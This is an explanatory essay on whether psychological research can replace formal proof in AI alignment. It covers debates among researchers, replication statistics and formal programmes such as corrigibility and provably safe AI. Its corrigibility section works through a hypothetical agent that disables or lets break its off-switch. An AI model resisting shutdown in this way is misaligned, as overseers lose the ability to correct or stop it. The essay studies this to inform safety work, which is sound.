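# Whether human psychology can substitute for formal methods in AI alignment research

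## What the question means

AI alignment is the task of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people intend or value, including in situations nobody tested. Researchers draw on both mathematics, in which they state assumptions exactly and derive what follows, and human psychology. Human psychology here means the findings, models and experimental methods of psychology and cognitive science, together with everyday reasoning about human character. It is relevant because the values in question belong to people, who also do much of the supervising. Some people fear, as one participant in a 2017 online exchange explained, that an appealing story about minds will tempt people to skip the exactness that safety requires. Both "psychology" and "formal methods" cover several activities, so whether one can substitute for the other depends on which activities a person means.

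### Alignment and language models

Definitions of alignment vary in ways that affect the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines it as the task of ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) adds that systems should act consistently with human values even when nobody monitors them. A common definition also includes an AI's goals and values, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, most current work deals only with behaviour because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Researchers can check behaviour by watching it, but a claim about goals is partly a claim about behaviour that nobody has seen yet. People most want a proof or a good theory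 of minds for this unseen behaviour.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called alignment: that a system performs its tasks reliably, that its use does not worsen society, and that a highly capable system does not steer the world towards ends people would reject. The paper calls the third ideal takeover avoidance and traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research on it around 2016. The case for proof is strongest for takeover avoidance, because nobody can learn from a failed test if the failure is a takeover.

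Most of the evidence about present-day AI concerns large language models, which developers train in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a web of simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights) learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a story about two rivals for a job requires some model of what each rival believes and wants, so a base model can portray many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on chosen examples and by using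 reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward and weakens those that earn a penalty. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers publish documents that describe how an assistant should behave, but they don't write the weights by hand, and nobody can yet tell from the weights what the system will do in a new case.

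### Three kinds of formal work

Formal methods, in the broad sense used here, are approaches that state their assumptions in mathematics and derive conclusions by proof. Some of this work describes ideal agents. Such an agent usually has a probability P(o | a) for each outcome o of each action a, and a utility u(o) for each outcome. It takes the action with the greatest sum of P(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes. Researchers can then ask what any agent of this kind would do if, for example, somebody tried to switch it off. No existing system fits the description exactly, and no computer could achieve some of the ideals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that exact Bayesian induction, the ideal way of inferring theories from data, is typically not computable in practice.

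In machine-checked verification, an engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a particular system must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the system meets it. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs can access. Its developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009, though they have found small defects in every class of unverified code around it.

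Other theorems concern procedures for learning and oversight. Many are about the reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number and is used either to train a system or to represent what a person wants. For example, most kinds of data about a person are consistent with more than one reward function, even when the data are infinite. Oversight methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges, can also be studied mathematically. Unlike most theorems about ideal agents and operating systems, these theorems usually involve a person, either as the source of the data or as the judge.

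### What a proof delivers

A proof's conclusion holds in every case its assumptions cover. No amount of testing can guarantee that, because a tester who finds no fault may have looked in the wrong places. But the assumptions themselves still need support. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that the hardware works and has not been tampered with, and that the hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on one type of processor, is correct. It adds that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that people have to validate them by other means.

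In a case from April 2026, the protection a proof gave did not extend beyond the code it covered. Ten AI agents had built a data-compression library and proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that decompressing a compressed input returns the original for any input under one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with 105 million automated trials. The trials exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose a crash in an unverified file parser and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which every running Lean program depends.

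The specification can also be wrong, and no proof will reveal the error. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. In the paper's collection of short textbook programs, 182 had a formal contract that did not match the English description, and all 182 passed verification. One contract for removing the front element of an array described removing the last element. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the intent-specification gap. The gap matters more as AI takes over the work of proving, because making proofs easier does not settle what people wanted.

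### Four jobs for psychology

Psychology can most directly help by describing the people whose values an AI system is meant to learn. Irving and Askell assume that these values are too complex for simple rules, so developers must ask people many questions and train a model on the answers. Those answers depend on how the questions are asked. Someone who chooses between A and B at a glance may choose differently after hearing an argument, and no one can work out from first principles which answer better reflects what that person values.

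Psychology can also describe the people who supervise AI systems. A supervisor may lack expertise, get tired, or readily accept evidence for what they already believe, and an AI system that learns to win approval may learn to exploit these weaknesses. The supervisor may also be the person whose values count, but describing them as a supervisor requires knowing which mistakes they make rather than what they care about.

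A bolder use of psychology is to draw conclusions about an AI's motives by analogy with the human mind. For example, a researcher might argue that a process similar to the one that leads people to care about others might produce similar care in a machine, or that a language model will behave somewhat like a human character because it learned from human writing.

Researchers can also apply psychology's methods, such as controlled experiments and personality tests, directly to AI systems. Experiments don't require assuming that the systems resemble people, because the experimenter only has to vary one feature of a situation and record what changes. A questionnaire that measures honesty in people, however, may measure something else in a language model.

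In all four jobs, the evidence consists of regularities with error rates, found in particular populations under particular conditions. Irving and Askell illustrate the dependence on population with the trust game, in which an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return, and the answer may differ in another culture. A regularity can also stop holding over time. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. This is fair evidence of a low failure rate (below about three per million miles, at 95 per cent confidence), provided conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively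 around them, the figure no longer applies.

### The chain of assurance

A person needs several things to be confident that an AI system is safe. Engineers distinguish between specification, which defines the desired behaviour; validation, which checks that the specification meets people's needs; and verification, which checks that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system's behaviour is to be proved safe. Without one, a proof can cover the system's outputs but not their effects.

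| Link | In the case of the car | Where claims about people enter |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What passengers, other road users and the public want | Throughout: whose wishes count, and what they are |
| Specification | Rules on collisions, traffic law and comfort | In terms such as "harm", and in any preferences learned from data |
| World model | Roads, weather, sensors, other traffic | In the predicted behaviour of drivers and pedestrians |
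| System | The software, including trained neural networks | In human feedback during training, and in any expectation that the software will generalise as a person would |
| Proof | A check that the system meets the specification within the world model | Nowhere |

Whether engineers give a system a specification or a reward function affects how much psychology they need. They must write a specification so that a system could, at least in principle, satisfy it completely and have no reason to push further. An unbounded reward function has no such stopping point, and hard optimisation tends to expose any difference between the rule and what people meant. For narrow purposes, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region, engineers routinely write adequate specifications with hardly any psychology. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because the harm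 depends on who follows the advice and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. One proposal is to define harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge the outcome, which makes a psychological claim central to the specification.

Mathematics can partly replace psychology in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to succeed for every one. An engineer then doesn't need to predict what a pedestrian will do, only to be confident that it lies in the set. But a larger set makes the proof harder. If a pedestrian may leap in front of the car at any moment, hardly any useful journey is provably safe. Narrowing the set to what pedestrians actually do makes the proof depend on an assumption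 about human psychology.

Such an assumption can include an error rate. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps within the model. The system will then stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The proof is still valid, but how much confidence it justifies depends on an empirical estimate of ε, which is a psychological estimate when people are the uncertain part of the model.

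### A strong claim and some weaker ones

Psychology substitutes for a formal result if it does the job the result would have done, rather than only supplying assumptions or questions for it. The strong claim is that psychology can replace proof, so that someone who understood minds well enough could be as confident about an AI's behaviour in untested cases as a proof would make them. But a psychological regularity that sometimes fails can't support a conclusion about every case. Anyone who holds the strong claim therefore has to find psychological laws without exceptions or argue that safety never required a conclusion about every case.

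It is much easier to defend using psychology to guide research than using it to supply the assumptions of a theorem. As a guide, psychology would suggest which failures to look for or which properties to define. A bad suggestion wastes some time, but experiments or mathematics can still correct it. Using psychology to supply assumptions is riskier because, if an assumption about people is false, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds even though the proof is still valid.

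A further claim is that psychological evidence can suffice while no proof is available. This matters now because, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, current quantitative methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. The *Singapore Consensus* also considers research into "model psychology" unlikely to be enough for very strong assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues think experimental tests alone are inadequate for safety-critical AI, and they compare the situation with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas later theory brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the demand for theory, though perhaps less clearly the demand for proof, since bridge engineers also rely on measured strengths of steel and concrete and allow a margin for error in them. Whether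 psychology can give AI developers equally dependable measurements is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for each of its four jobs.

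## The dispute among alignment researchers

### Sotala's case for psychology

In 2017, guides for people who wanted to work on AI safety told them to study mathematics and computer science. In *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety*, Kaj Sotala (2017) agreed that everyone in the field needs at least basic proficiency in both, but worried that the guides hardly ever mentioned psychology or cognitive science. He also described four lines of work that would benefit from people with that background.

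Social psychology could help build a safety culture among AI researchers, for instance by showing what leads them to choose safer designs. Psychology could also help define human values, which nobody understands well enough to write down formally and program into an AI. Sotala thought only a psychology-focused research programme could fill this gap, and described the existing papers, including one of his own, as very preliminary.

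The rest of the proposed work uses human psychology as evidence about machines. Studies of human expertise could improve forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sotala had already used such studies to argue that AI systems might plausibly become major actors within days or weeks. The last problem came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation known for mathematical work on ideal agents, and concerns what it calls multi-level world models. Suppose engineers build an AI to make diamonds, and it then learns that the things it calls diamonds consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. It still has to be able to count the diamonds. People cope with such changes, so Sotala suggested studying how they do it. He thought the brain may choose between mental models partly by reinforcement learning,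 but admitted that this was not much of a lead, because nearly everything people do seems to involve reinforcement learning.

MIRI wanted a formal solution to the diamond problem, and Sotala offered psychology as a source of clues to one. He made a stronger claim about human values, that psychology was indispensable for defining them, but such a definition would still be an input to a formal method rather than a replacement for it. When someone asked why others in the field didn't share his view, Sotala guessed that most of them came from mathematics or computer science and hadn't looked at the problems from a psychological perspective. He also acknowledged that they might disagree because he was wrong.

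### Why one commenter approved of the neglect

One commenter agreed that AI safety neglected psychology but thought the neglect was advisable. The commenter, who did not work directly in AI safety, had moved from computer science through mathematics and psychology to philosophy. The evidence differs between the reply's claims.

The commenter argued that many people have ideas about psychology because everybody has a mind and feels like an expert on it, and that many of these ideas are wildly mistaken. The commenter thought that a degree in psychology or cognitive science does not generally teach the precision AI safety needs, whereas mathematics and its applied branches do. Anyone who wanted to contribute through psychology should therefore, in the commenter's view, become an expert in mathematics first.

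A cognitive science student later disputed this. Mathematics, AI and computer science made up more than 60 per cent of the student's courses, and these were often the same courses that students of those subjects took. The student admitted to being behind people who studied nothing else, but saw no good reason to think cognitive scientists were too imprecise to contribute. This example shows that the choice between the two kinds of training is partly artificial, though one student's courses don't tell us much about psychologists in general, and a clinical or social psychologist may take far less mathematics. The commenter's remark about mistaken ideas also counts more against everyday reasoning about minds than against psychology, since psychologists run controlled experiments because intuition is a poor guide.

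*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how exact psychologists' published work is. It covers 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams tried to obtain the published numbers from the original data. When they started from the final dataset, they could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent of the articles. When they started from the raw data, the figure fell to 28.4 per cent, and for 37.3 per cent of the articles they couldn't reproduce the results at all. Much of the difficulty was in reconstructing how the researchers had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. This is a poor record for anyone who wants to base a safety argument on such papers. It doesn't establish the commenter's comparison, though, which would require a similar check on people with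 mathematical training who do similar work.

The commenter worried more about who would respond to a call for psychology. The story that knowledge of people can make AI safe is appealing, and people without mathematical training might use it to justify potentially dangerous AI research. In 2017 they could do only limited damage, because advancing AI capabilities took much the same skills as safety research. The commenter expected this protection to weaken as machine learning became more powerful and easier to use, and it has. The ten AI agents that built and verified a data-compression library in 2026 did work that would once have taken trained programmers and logicians. But such tools make rigorous work easier as well as careless work, since a psychologist could use them to obtain a machine-checked proof.

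It is hard to establish whether the appeal of psychology has led anyone to abandon rigour. The commenter gave no example, and neither did anyone who replied. Sotala had asked for specialists and full research programmes, which did not imply skipping the difficult parts, but the commenter was worried about the audience rather than the advocates. *A research agenda for psychology and AI*, a later list of possible projects, offers at most a mild case of looseness. It includes a warning that its author had not thoroughly checked which of the ideas other people had already carried out, an omission that might waste somebody's time but is far from making the research dangerous.

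The commenter also expected people to become too optimistic about applying human psychology to AI minds. This concern applies to takeoff forecasts and world models, where Sotala wanted to reason from people to machines, but not to a study of what persuades AI researchers to be careful. Language models learn from human writing, which gives the analogy between human and AI minds some basis it lacked in 2017 but could also make a false resemblance more convincing.

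In the same reply, the commenter conceded that AI safety might well turn out to be easier than people think, and that insights from psychology and philosophy would be a key reason. Such insights might provide tools that work on minds in general and are more robust than tools designed for utility functions. But the commenter doubted that sending more people into psychology would make such insights more likely, and thought it would probably make safe AI less likely overall. Sotala and the commenter both believed that psychology could matter a great deal, but they disagreed about the effect of advising people to go into it, and neither had data on this.

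### Whom to recruit, and for what

Peter McIntyre replied in the comments under Sotala's post on behalf of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose reading list Sotala had criticised. He first explained that the list was for technical research and that the organisation also advised people on other routes. Sotala objected that human values and world models were technical problems too. McIntyre agreed, but thought that for most people, all else being equal, machine learning was more useful to learn than psychology. He added that a person's own aptitude could outweigh this general advice, and that the more people attack a problem with one set of tools, the stronger the reason for others to learn different ones.

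Sotala accepted this, agreeing that AI safety researchers should learn machine learning if they had to choose between it and psychology. That left little disagreement about what a typical newcomer should study. The remaining question was how many psychology specialists the field needed, and McIntyre's second qualification implies that the answer depends on how many it already has.

In *Call for cognitive science in AI safety*, Linda Linsefors wrote as someone with a background in physics and mathematics who felt the lack of psychological knowledge. She could say roughly what she preferred within the range of her own experience. But her values were inconsistent, conflicted with each other and changed over time, so extrapolating them to distant futures seemed extremely dangerous to her. She wanted psychologists to study what preferences consist of, what makes people care about others, and whether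 engineers could replicate that care. Three people cosigned the call.

Linsefors also asked that technical researchers not set the agenda for the psychologists, and that each field follow its own curiosity while grounding its work in the other's knowledge. This partly answers the fear about rigour, because mathematicians can point out gaps in the arguments of psychologists who work with them. It would work less well for the people the commenter had in mind, who might not look for such collaborators.

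Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, made a more ambitious case in an August 2017 comment on Sotala's post. He thought AI safety researchers were picturing the wrong kind of mind. They seemed to assume a powerful learning system with a general-purpose utility function, which they would then have to match exactly to human morality. Miller argued that no animal mind arose that way. Evolution produced many mechanisms specialised for certain problems, with emotions and motivations to coordinate them. One can describe these mechanisms as if they served a utility function, but they evolved for reproductive success. Even the mechanisms behind morality, such as those for favouring relatives, returning favours and policing norms, are separate and often conflict.

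Miller granted that engineers might build a general intelligence with some other design, but said there was no proof of concept. Large language models have since weakened that point, because a fairly uniform training procedure gives them a wide range of abilities without anything like an evolved set of specialised mechanisms. His criticism of the utility function remains more convincing. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so a theorem about ideal agents may not apply to one, though it doesn't follow that a theory of evolved minds does.

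### Whether facts about people settle what is good

Another participant in the 2017 exchange considered defining human values a problem for philosophy rather than psychology. Psychologists can discover what people believe to be good, the participant argued, but those beliefs may be wrong, and an AI that faithfully served a corrupt government or a racist electorate would be doing wrong. The participant cited Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) against those who expect brain research to solve the problem.

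Selim Berker criticized an argument based on the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene and his colleagues gave people moral dilemmas and recorded their brain activity. In one dilemma, the driver of a runaway trolley can turn it away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of turning it. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove. Greene hypothesized that emotional processes drive the judgement against pushing, while slower, unemotional processes drive the judgement that five lives outweigh one. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that people have reason to distrust the first kind of judgement but not the second.

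Berker tried to find out which step of this argument needed the brain scans. The best version he could construct has two premises: the judgement against pushing responds to how "up close and personal" the harm is, and closeness makes no moral difference. It concludes that the judgement deserves less weight. The scans support neither premise, and the argument is just as plausible without any mention of emotion. The second premise is itself a moral intuition, which the philosopher holds independently of any experiment. Berker also doubted the first premise, because philosophers have spent decades looking for the feature that separates such cases and have kept finding counterexamples.

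Berker did leave neuroscience an indirect role. Suppose a brain region active during certain dilemmas is also involved, in other settings, in distinguishing deliberate actions from accidental ones. A philosopher might then check whether intention separates those dilemmas from the others. Berker compares this to a mathematician friend who suggests trying a particular theorem. The suggestion may lead to a proof, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on the friend. Similarly, a psychological finding may help researchers decide what to prove about an AI system, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on that finding.

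Greene (2010) prepared a reply, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he described as a work in progress. In the 2017 exchange, a participant defended Greene by reading his argument as conditional. If two people agree that they should give up beliefs that come from unreliable mental processes, then evidence about which processes are unreliable bears on which moral judgements they should keep. The reasoning is valid, but its moral assumptions are in the agreement about what counts as unreliable, which is roughly where Berker had located them. The same participant found Greene's brain-imaging evidence unconvincing.

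Sotala agreed with Berker's criticism of Greene and offered a different argument. Moral philosophers have traditionally looked for explicit principles that define what is good, but no existing set would give acceptable results if engineers programmed it into a powerful AI. A machine told to maximise pleasure, for example, might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. Sotala thought no list of principles short enough for people to write down would do better. Philosophers can't give even "man" an exact definition without counterexamples, yet people use the concept without trouble, apparently because their brains build complicated statistical models of it. Machine learning can also build such models, so a system might learn to give moral answers that the vast majority of people would accept. Psychology could narrow down which kinds of model to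 try.

This argument treats "good" as more or less what people would accept as good after reflection, and the other participants objected to that definition. One pointed out that there may be no moral view that most people would accept, and that agreement would not make such a view true. Another thought the argument begged the question, since it rejected moral theories because people would dislike the results. Sotala answered that physics, too, advances by consensus among experts who have examined the evidence. The reply was that nobody studies physics by studying the psychology of physicists, which is a good objection to the claim that psychology discovers moral truth. Sotala's fallback position, which is harder to refute, is that even someone who believes in no moral truth and wants an AI to serve a single person still needs a way to work out what that person values.

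How much the objection matters depends on what alignment is supposed to achieve. If the goal is AI that does what humans want, as in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, facts about what people want help define that goal. If the goal is AI that does what is right, researchers also need a moral premise, which no experiment can supply. A proof can't supply one either, because it takes its specification as given, so the objection limits psychology without giving formal methods an advantage.

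### How much of psychology replicates

Another comment on the 2017 post suggested that AI researchers had perhaps been prudent to ignore psychology, given its replication crisis. The crisis arose when psychologists repeated published experiments with new participants and often failed to get the same results. In the best-known attempt, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals and reported the results in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). The original researchers had reported a positive result in 97 of the studies. If all 97 effects had been real and of the reported size, about 89 should have reached statistical significance again, but only 35 did.

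A larger project, part of a programme called SCORE, reported in April 2026. The programme involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the replication results and covers several disciplines besides psychology. In the table, r is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they correspond perfectly.

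| | Open Science Collaboration | *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 psychology studies, published in 2008 | 274 claims from 164 papers, published 2009–2018 |
| Significant in the original direction | 36% of studies | 55.1% of claims; 49.3% of papers |
| Typical effect size, original and replication | Mean r of 0.403 and 0.197 | Median r of 0.25 and 0.10 |
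| Range across measures of success | 36–68% | 28.6–74.8% |

The two projects sampled different sets of journals and disciplines, so the higher rate in the later one doesn't show that psychology improved. The effect sizes matter at least as much as these rates to anyone using the findings. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and a correlation of 0.10 for about 1 per cent. A designer who relied on the original figure would greatly overestimate how well the finding predicts what people do.

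A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulations to show that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information to decide. Pooling each SCORE pair with methods that correct for likely bias in the original led to rejection of the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2 to 81.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Many of the effects are therefore probably real, but the pooled estimates were much closer to the replications' small effects than to the originals' larger ones.

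Reliability also varies within psychology. In the Open Science Collaboration's sample, about half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated (48 and 53 per cent in two journals), compared with 23 and 29 per cent in social psychology. Cognitive psychologists more often test each participant under several conditions, which makes a real effect easier to detect. The lower rate in social psychology is a difficulty for Sotala's programme, since a study of safety culture would draw mainly on that field. Work on how people form judgements or handle concepts would draw on somewhat more reliable findings.

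The danger grows when a design relies on several findings at once. If it needs three, each with an independent 55 per cent chance of replicating, the probability that all three will replicate is 0.55³, or about 17 per cent. A sensible designer wouldn't choose findings at random, and a famous result that many laboratories have confirmed deserves far more trust than an average one. Still, the calculation shows why a designer should check each finding before building on it.

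Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, proposed systematically using knowledge of the human mind to help AI systems learn human values. They expected these systems to infer values by observing behaviour, and thought such knowledge could give them a better starting point. The systems would then need fewer examples, and those that act in the world while learning would have less opportunity to do harm. The paper sketched human values as a combination of values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. A mistaken starting point could undo the benefit, so they wanted researchers to identify the "linchpin" findings on which the rest depend and try to replicate them first.

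Sarma and colleagues suggested starting by replicating the findings behind theories of emotion. Some researchers think evolution built the basic emotions into the brain, while others think people largely construct them through social inference. An AI designer who chose the wrong theory might look for universal values where there are only local ones. Both sides may accept the same data, so replication alone can't resolve this kind of dispute. The proposal therefore also included workshops and structured debate among experts. The note was deliberately brief and did not list the studies to repeat.

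Mackenzie (2026) reports in *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* that the findings of several foundational brain-imaging studies do not hold up in follow-up research. Brain science was meant to be one of the main supports of the proposal to replace formal methods with psychology. Yet the replication crisis is a stronger argument against borrowing old results than against using psychology's methods. An alignment researcher can run a new experiment with a large sample and a published analysis plan. Psychologists have also measured how often their findings fail to replicate, which gives a designer some idea of how much to discount a finding. Even a finding that replicates in people may not apply to an AI system, because the system may not resemble people in the relevant way.

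### The argument from time

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues for psychology because he thinks that applying formal methods to deep neural networks is mostly unrealistic, and that the world will not pause long enough for anyone to develop a more systematic approach. He expects the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to consist of agents built around language models or similar systems. Such an agent would have a mixture of goals, values and habits from its users' instructions, its post-training and the text it first learned to predict. If it kept learning after release, its understanding of its own goals could also change.

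Herd concedes that psychology can't establish anything with certainty. But human behaviour is predictable in broad outline even when the details are not. An ethical person generally behaves ethically despite some unethical thoughts, because their other motives keep those thoughts in check. Herd hopes that an AI with mostly good motivations could be safe in the same way.

The argument is that formal methods will arrive too late and that something less exact will be good enough. The first claim doesn't support the second, because both approaches could fail. Herd's practical proposal doesn't depend entirely on the comparison with ethical people. He wants developers to make following instructions an AI agent's dominant motive and to give those instructions carefully. He thinks this could work with modest effort, though he is unsure that developers will make even that effort.

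One person who replied to Herd still considered mathematics the best tool because, with stakes so high, it is very valuable to understand something well enough to do mathematics on it. This person argued that if mathematicians need a hundred years, people should look for a way to give them that time, however unlikely it seems, but also wondered how much of this was strategy and how much was temperament. Herd answered that mathematics might be best if time were unlimited. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether anyone can slow AI development, a question that can't be settled with mathematics or psychology.

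Another participant proposed borrowing from the theory of nonlinear systems. A nearly aligned AI would regard its remaining misalignment as a flaw and try to correct it, or help people to do so. Researchers could then study whether repeated corrections converge on the right values, and how good the starting point has to be. In a simple version, each round multiplies the remaining error by a factor k. The error grows if k is greater than one, but if k is one half, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to get alignment exactly right at the first attempt.

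The mathematics is easy, but k is hard to know because it depends on whether the AI wants to be corrected and whether it can recognise an improvement. The participant thought it nearly enough for the system to understand that killing everyone is bad, which language models already did. But a system can represent a moral rule accurately without acting on it, so the argument needs evidence about the system's motivation as well as its knowledge. Researchers could use a formal model of convergence to work out which psychological fact about the AI to look for, but not to establish whether that fact holds.

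Herd's estimate of how slowly formal work would proceed now looks less reliable, because AI systems have begun to write proofs. People must still write the specification, however. The *Singapore Consensus* expresses doubts about both quantitative methods and "model psychology", so it fits Herd's pessimism about proof better than his hope for a less exact approach.

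## What formal programmes have delivered

Herd's argument from time depends on how much formal methods can deliver before very powerful AI arrives. Researchers have applied these methods to AI safety for well over a decade, so there is a record to assess. The earliest large programme studied agents that nobody could build.

### Ideal agents at MIRI

MIRI, the organisation behind the diamond problem, spent much of the 2010s on what it called agent foundations. Without a particular AI design in mind, its researchers tried to define what it would mean for an ideal agent to reason well, choose well and accept correction. They reasoned that people who couldn't describe good behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power would be unlikely to get it right for a real one.

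In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to define an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if somebody switches it off, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of that. Leaving the switch alone is worth 7. If disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1, doing so is worth 9, so the agent disables it. An obvious repair is to give the agent a compensating 10 units whenever somebody uses the switch. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10, so the agent no longer gains by disabling it, but it doesn't gain by maintaining it either. If maintenance reduces its utility by 0.1, the agent will let the switch break, because 10 is more than 9.9. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. Their work was still useful, because such problems are easy to miss when an agent is only described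 in words, as one that "doesn't mind being switched off".

MIRI's best-known positive result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real reasoner does. A person who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π can sensibly assign a 10 per cent probability to it being a 7, although the answer is already fixed. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues asked what makes such probabilities reasonable.

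"Logical Induction" models a reasoner as an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which serves as the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is any reasonably fast computer program that buys and sells shares according to the prices. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can increase its possible winnings without limit while keeping its possible losses within a fixed limit.

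Suppose the theorem prover will eventually prove every sentence in some easily generated series, but the market keeps pricing them at 0.40. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of 0.60 and buy another. The trader never has more than 0.40 at risk, and after a thousand proofs it has made 600. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making this mistake. It learns to recognise such a series and gives the later sentences high probabilities before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that satisfies the definition, and proved that its probabilities become consistent with one another in the limit.

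Psychologists could not have reached this result by studying people, because people's beliefs about mathematics don't satisfy the definition. But it didn't give developers a way to make a neural network safe. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorems set no useful limit on how long its probabilities take to become good. Training a network doesn't produce a market whose prices an engineer can inspect. The theory also deals with an agent's beliefs, while much of the worry about AI is about how it would act on them.

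By 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, seemed to have lost hope that this kind of work would be enough. An independent researcher who used similar methods disagreed. He thought they were mainly useful for specification and design, where mathematics could express a safety property more clearly than English or code, and he listed about a dozen papers that had done so. The list is fair evidence of conceptual progress, but most of the papers deliberately leave out how any particular learning algorithm works, so researchers still have to show that a trained network has the property. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

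### AI that comes with a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way for people to use an untrusted AI without understanding its network. The AI would supply a proof with each design or action, and a simple program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof before allowing anything to happen. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one can be extremely hard. They argued that this gives people an advantage over any AI, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false.

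Dalrymple and colleagues gave the approach its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Besides the world model and the specification, they require a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that others can check. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would have to describe what each DNA sequence might do once it left the machine. The specification would set a conservative limit on the risk of harm. The verifier would show that the machine stays within this limit for every sequence it makes.

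Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has symbols for most of the things people fear from AI. He pointed to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that part of the landing system's design was free of internal errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. If verification had removed every software failure, the failure rate would have fallen to about 40 per cent.

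The DNA machine is a much harder case. Dickson argued that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the body together over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to measure the body's starting state, and a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of brain had taken up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson may have set the standard too high, since toxicologists and engineers often establish safe limits without simulating every atom. But such limits are estimates with margins, and Tegmark and Omohundro had promised more than that.

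Dickson also asked how the owner of a DNA machine could know that a proof described that machine. A manufacturer could send a valid proof about a different circuit board. With a chatbot on a distant server, the user can't inspect the hardware. Any guarantee would therefore need continual physical inspections, which weakens the claim that people who distrust each other need only check the proof.

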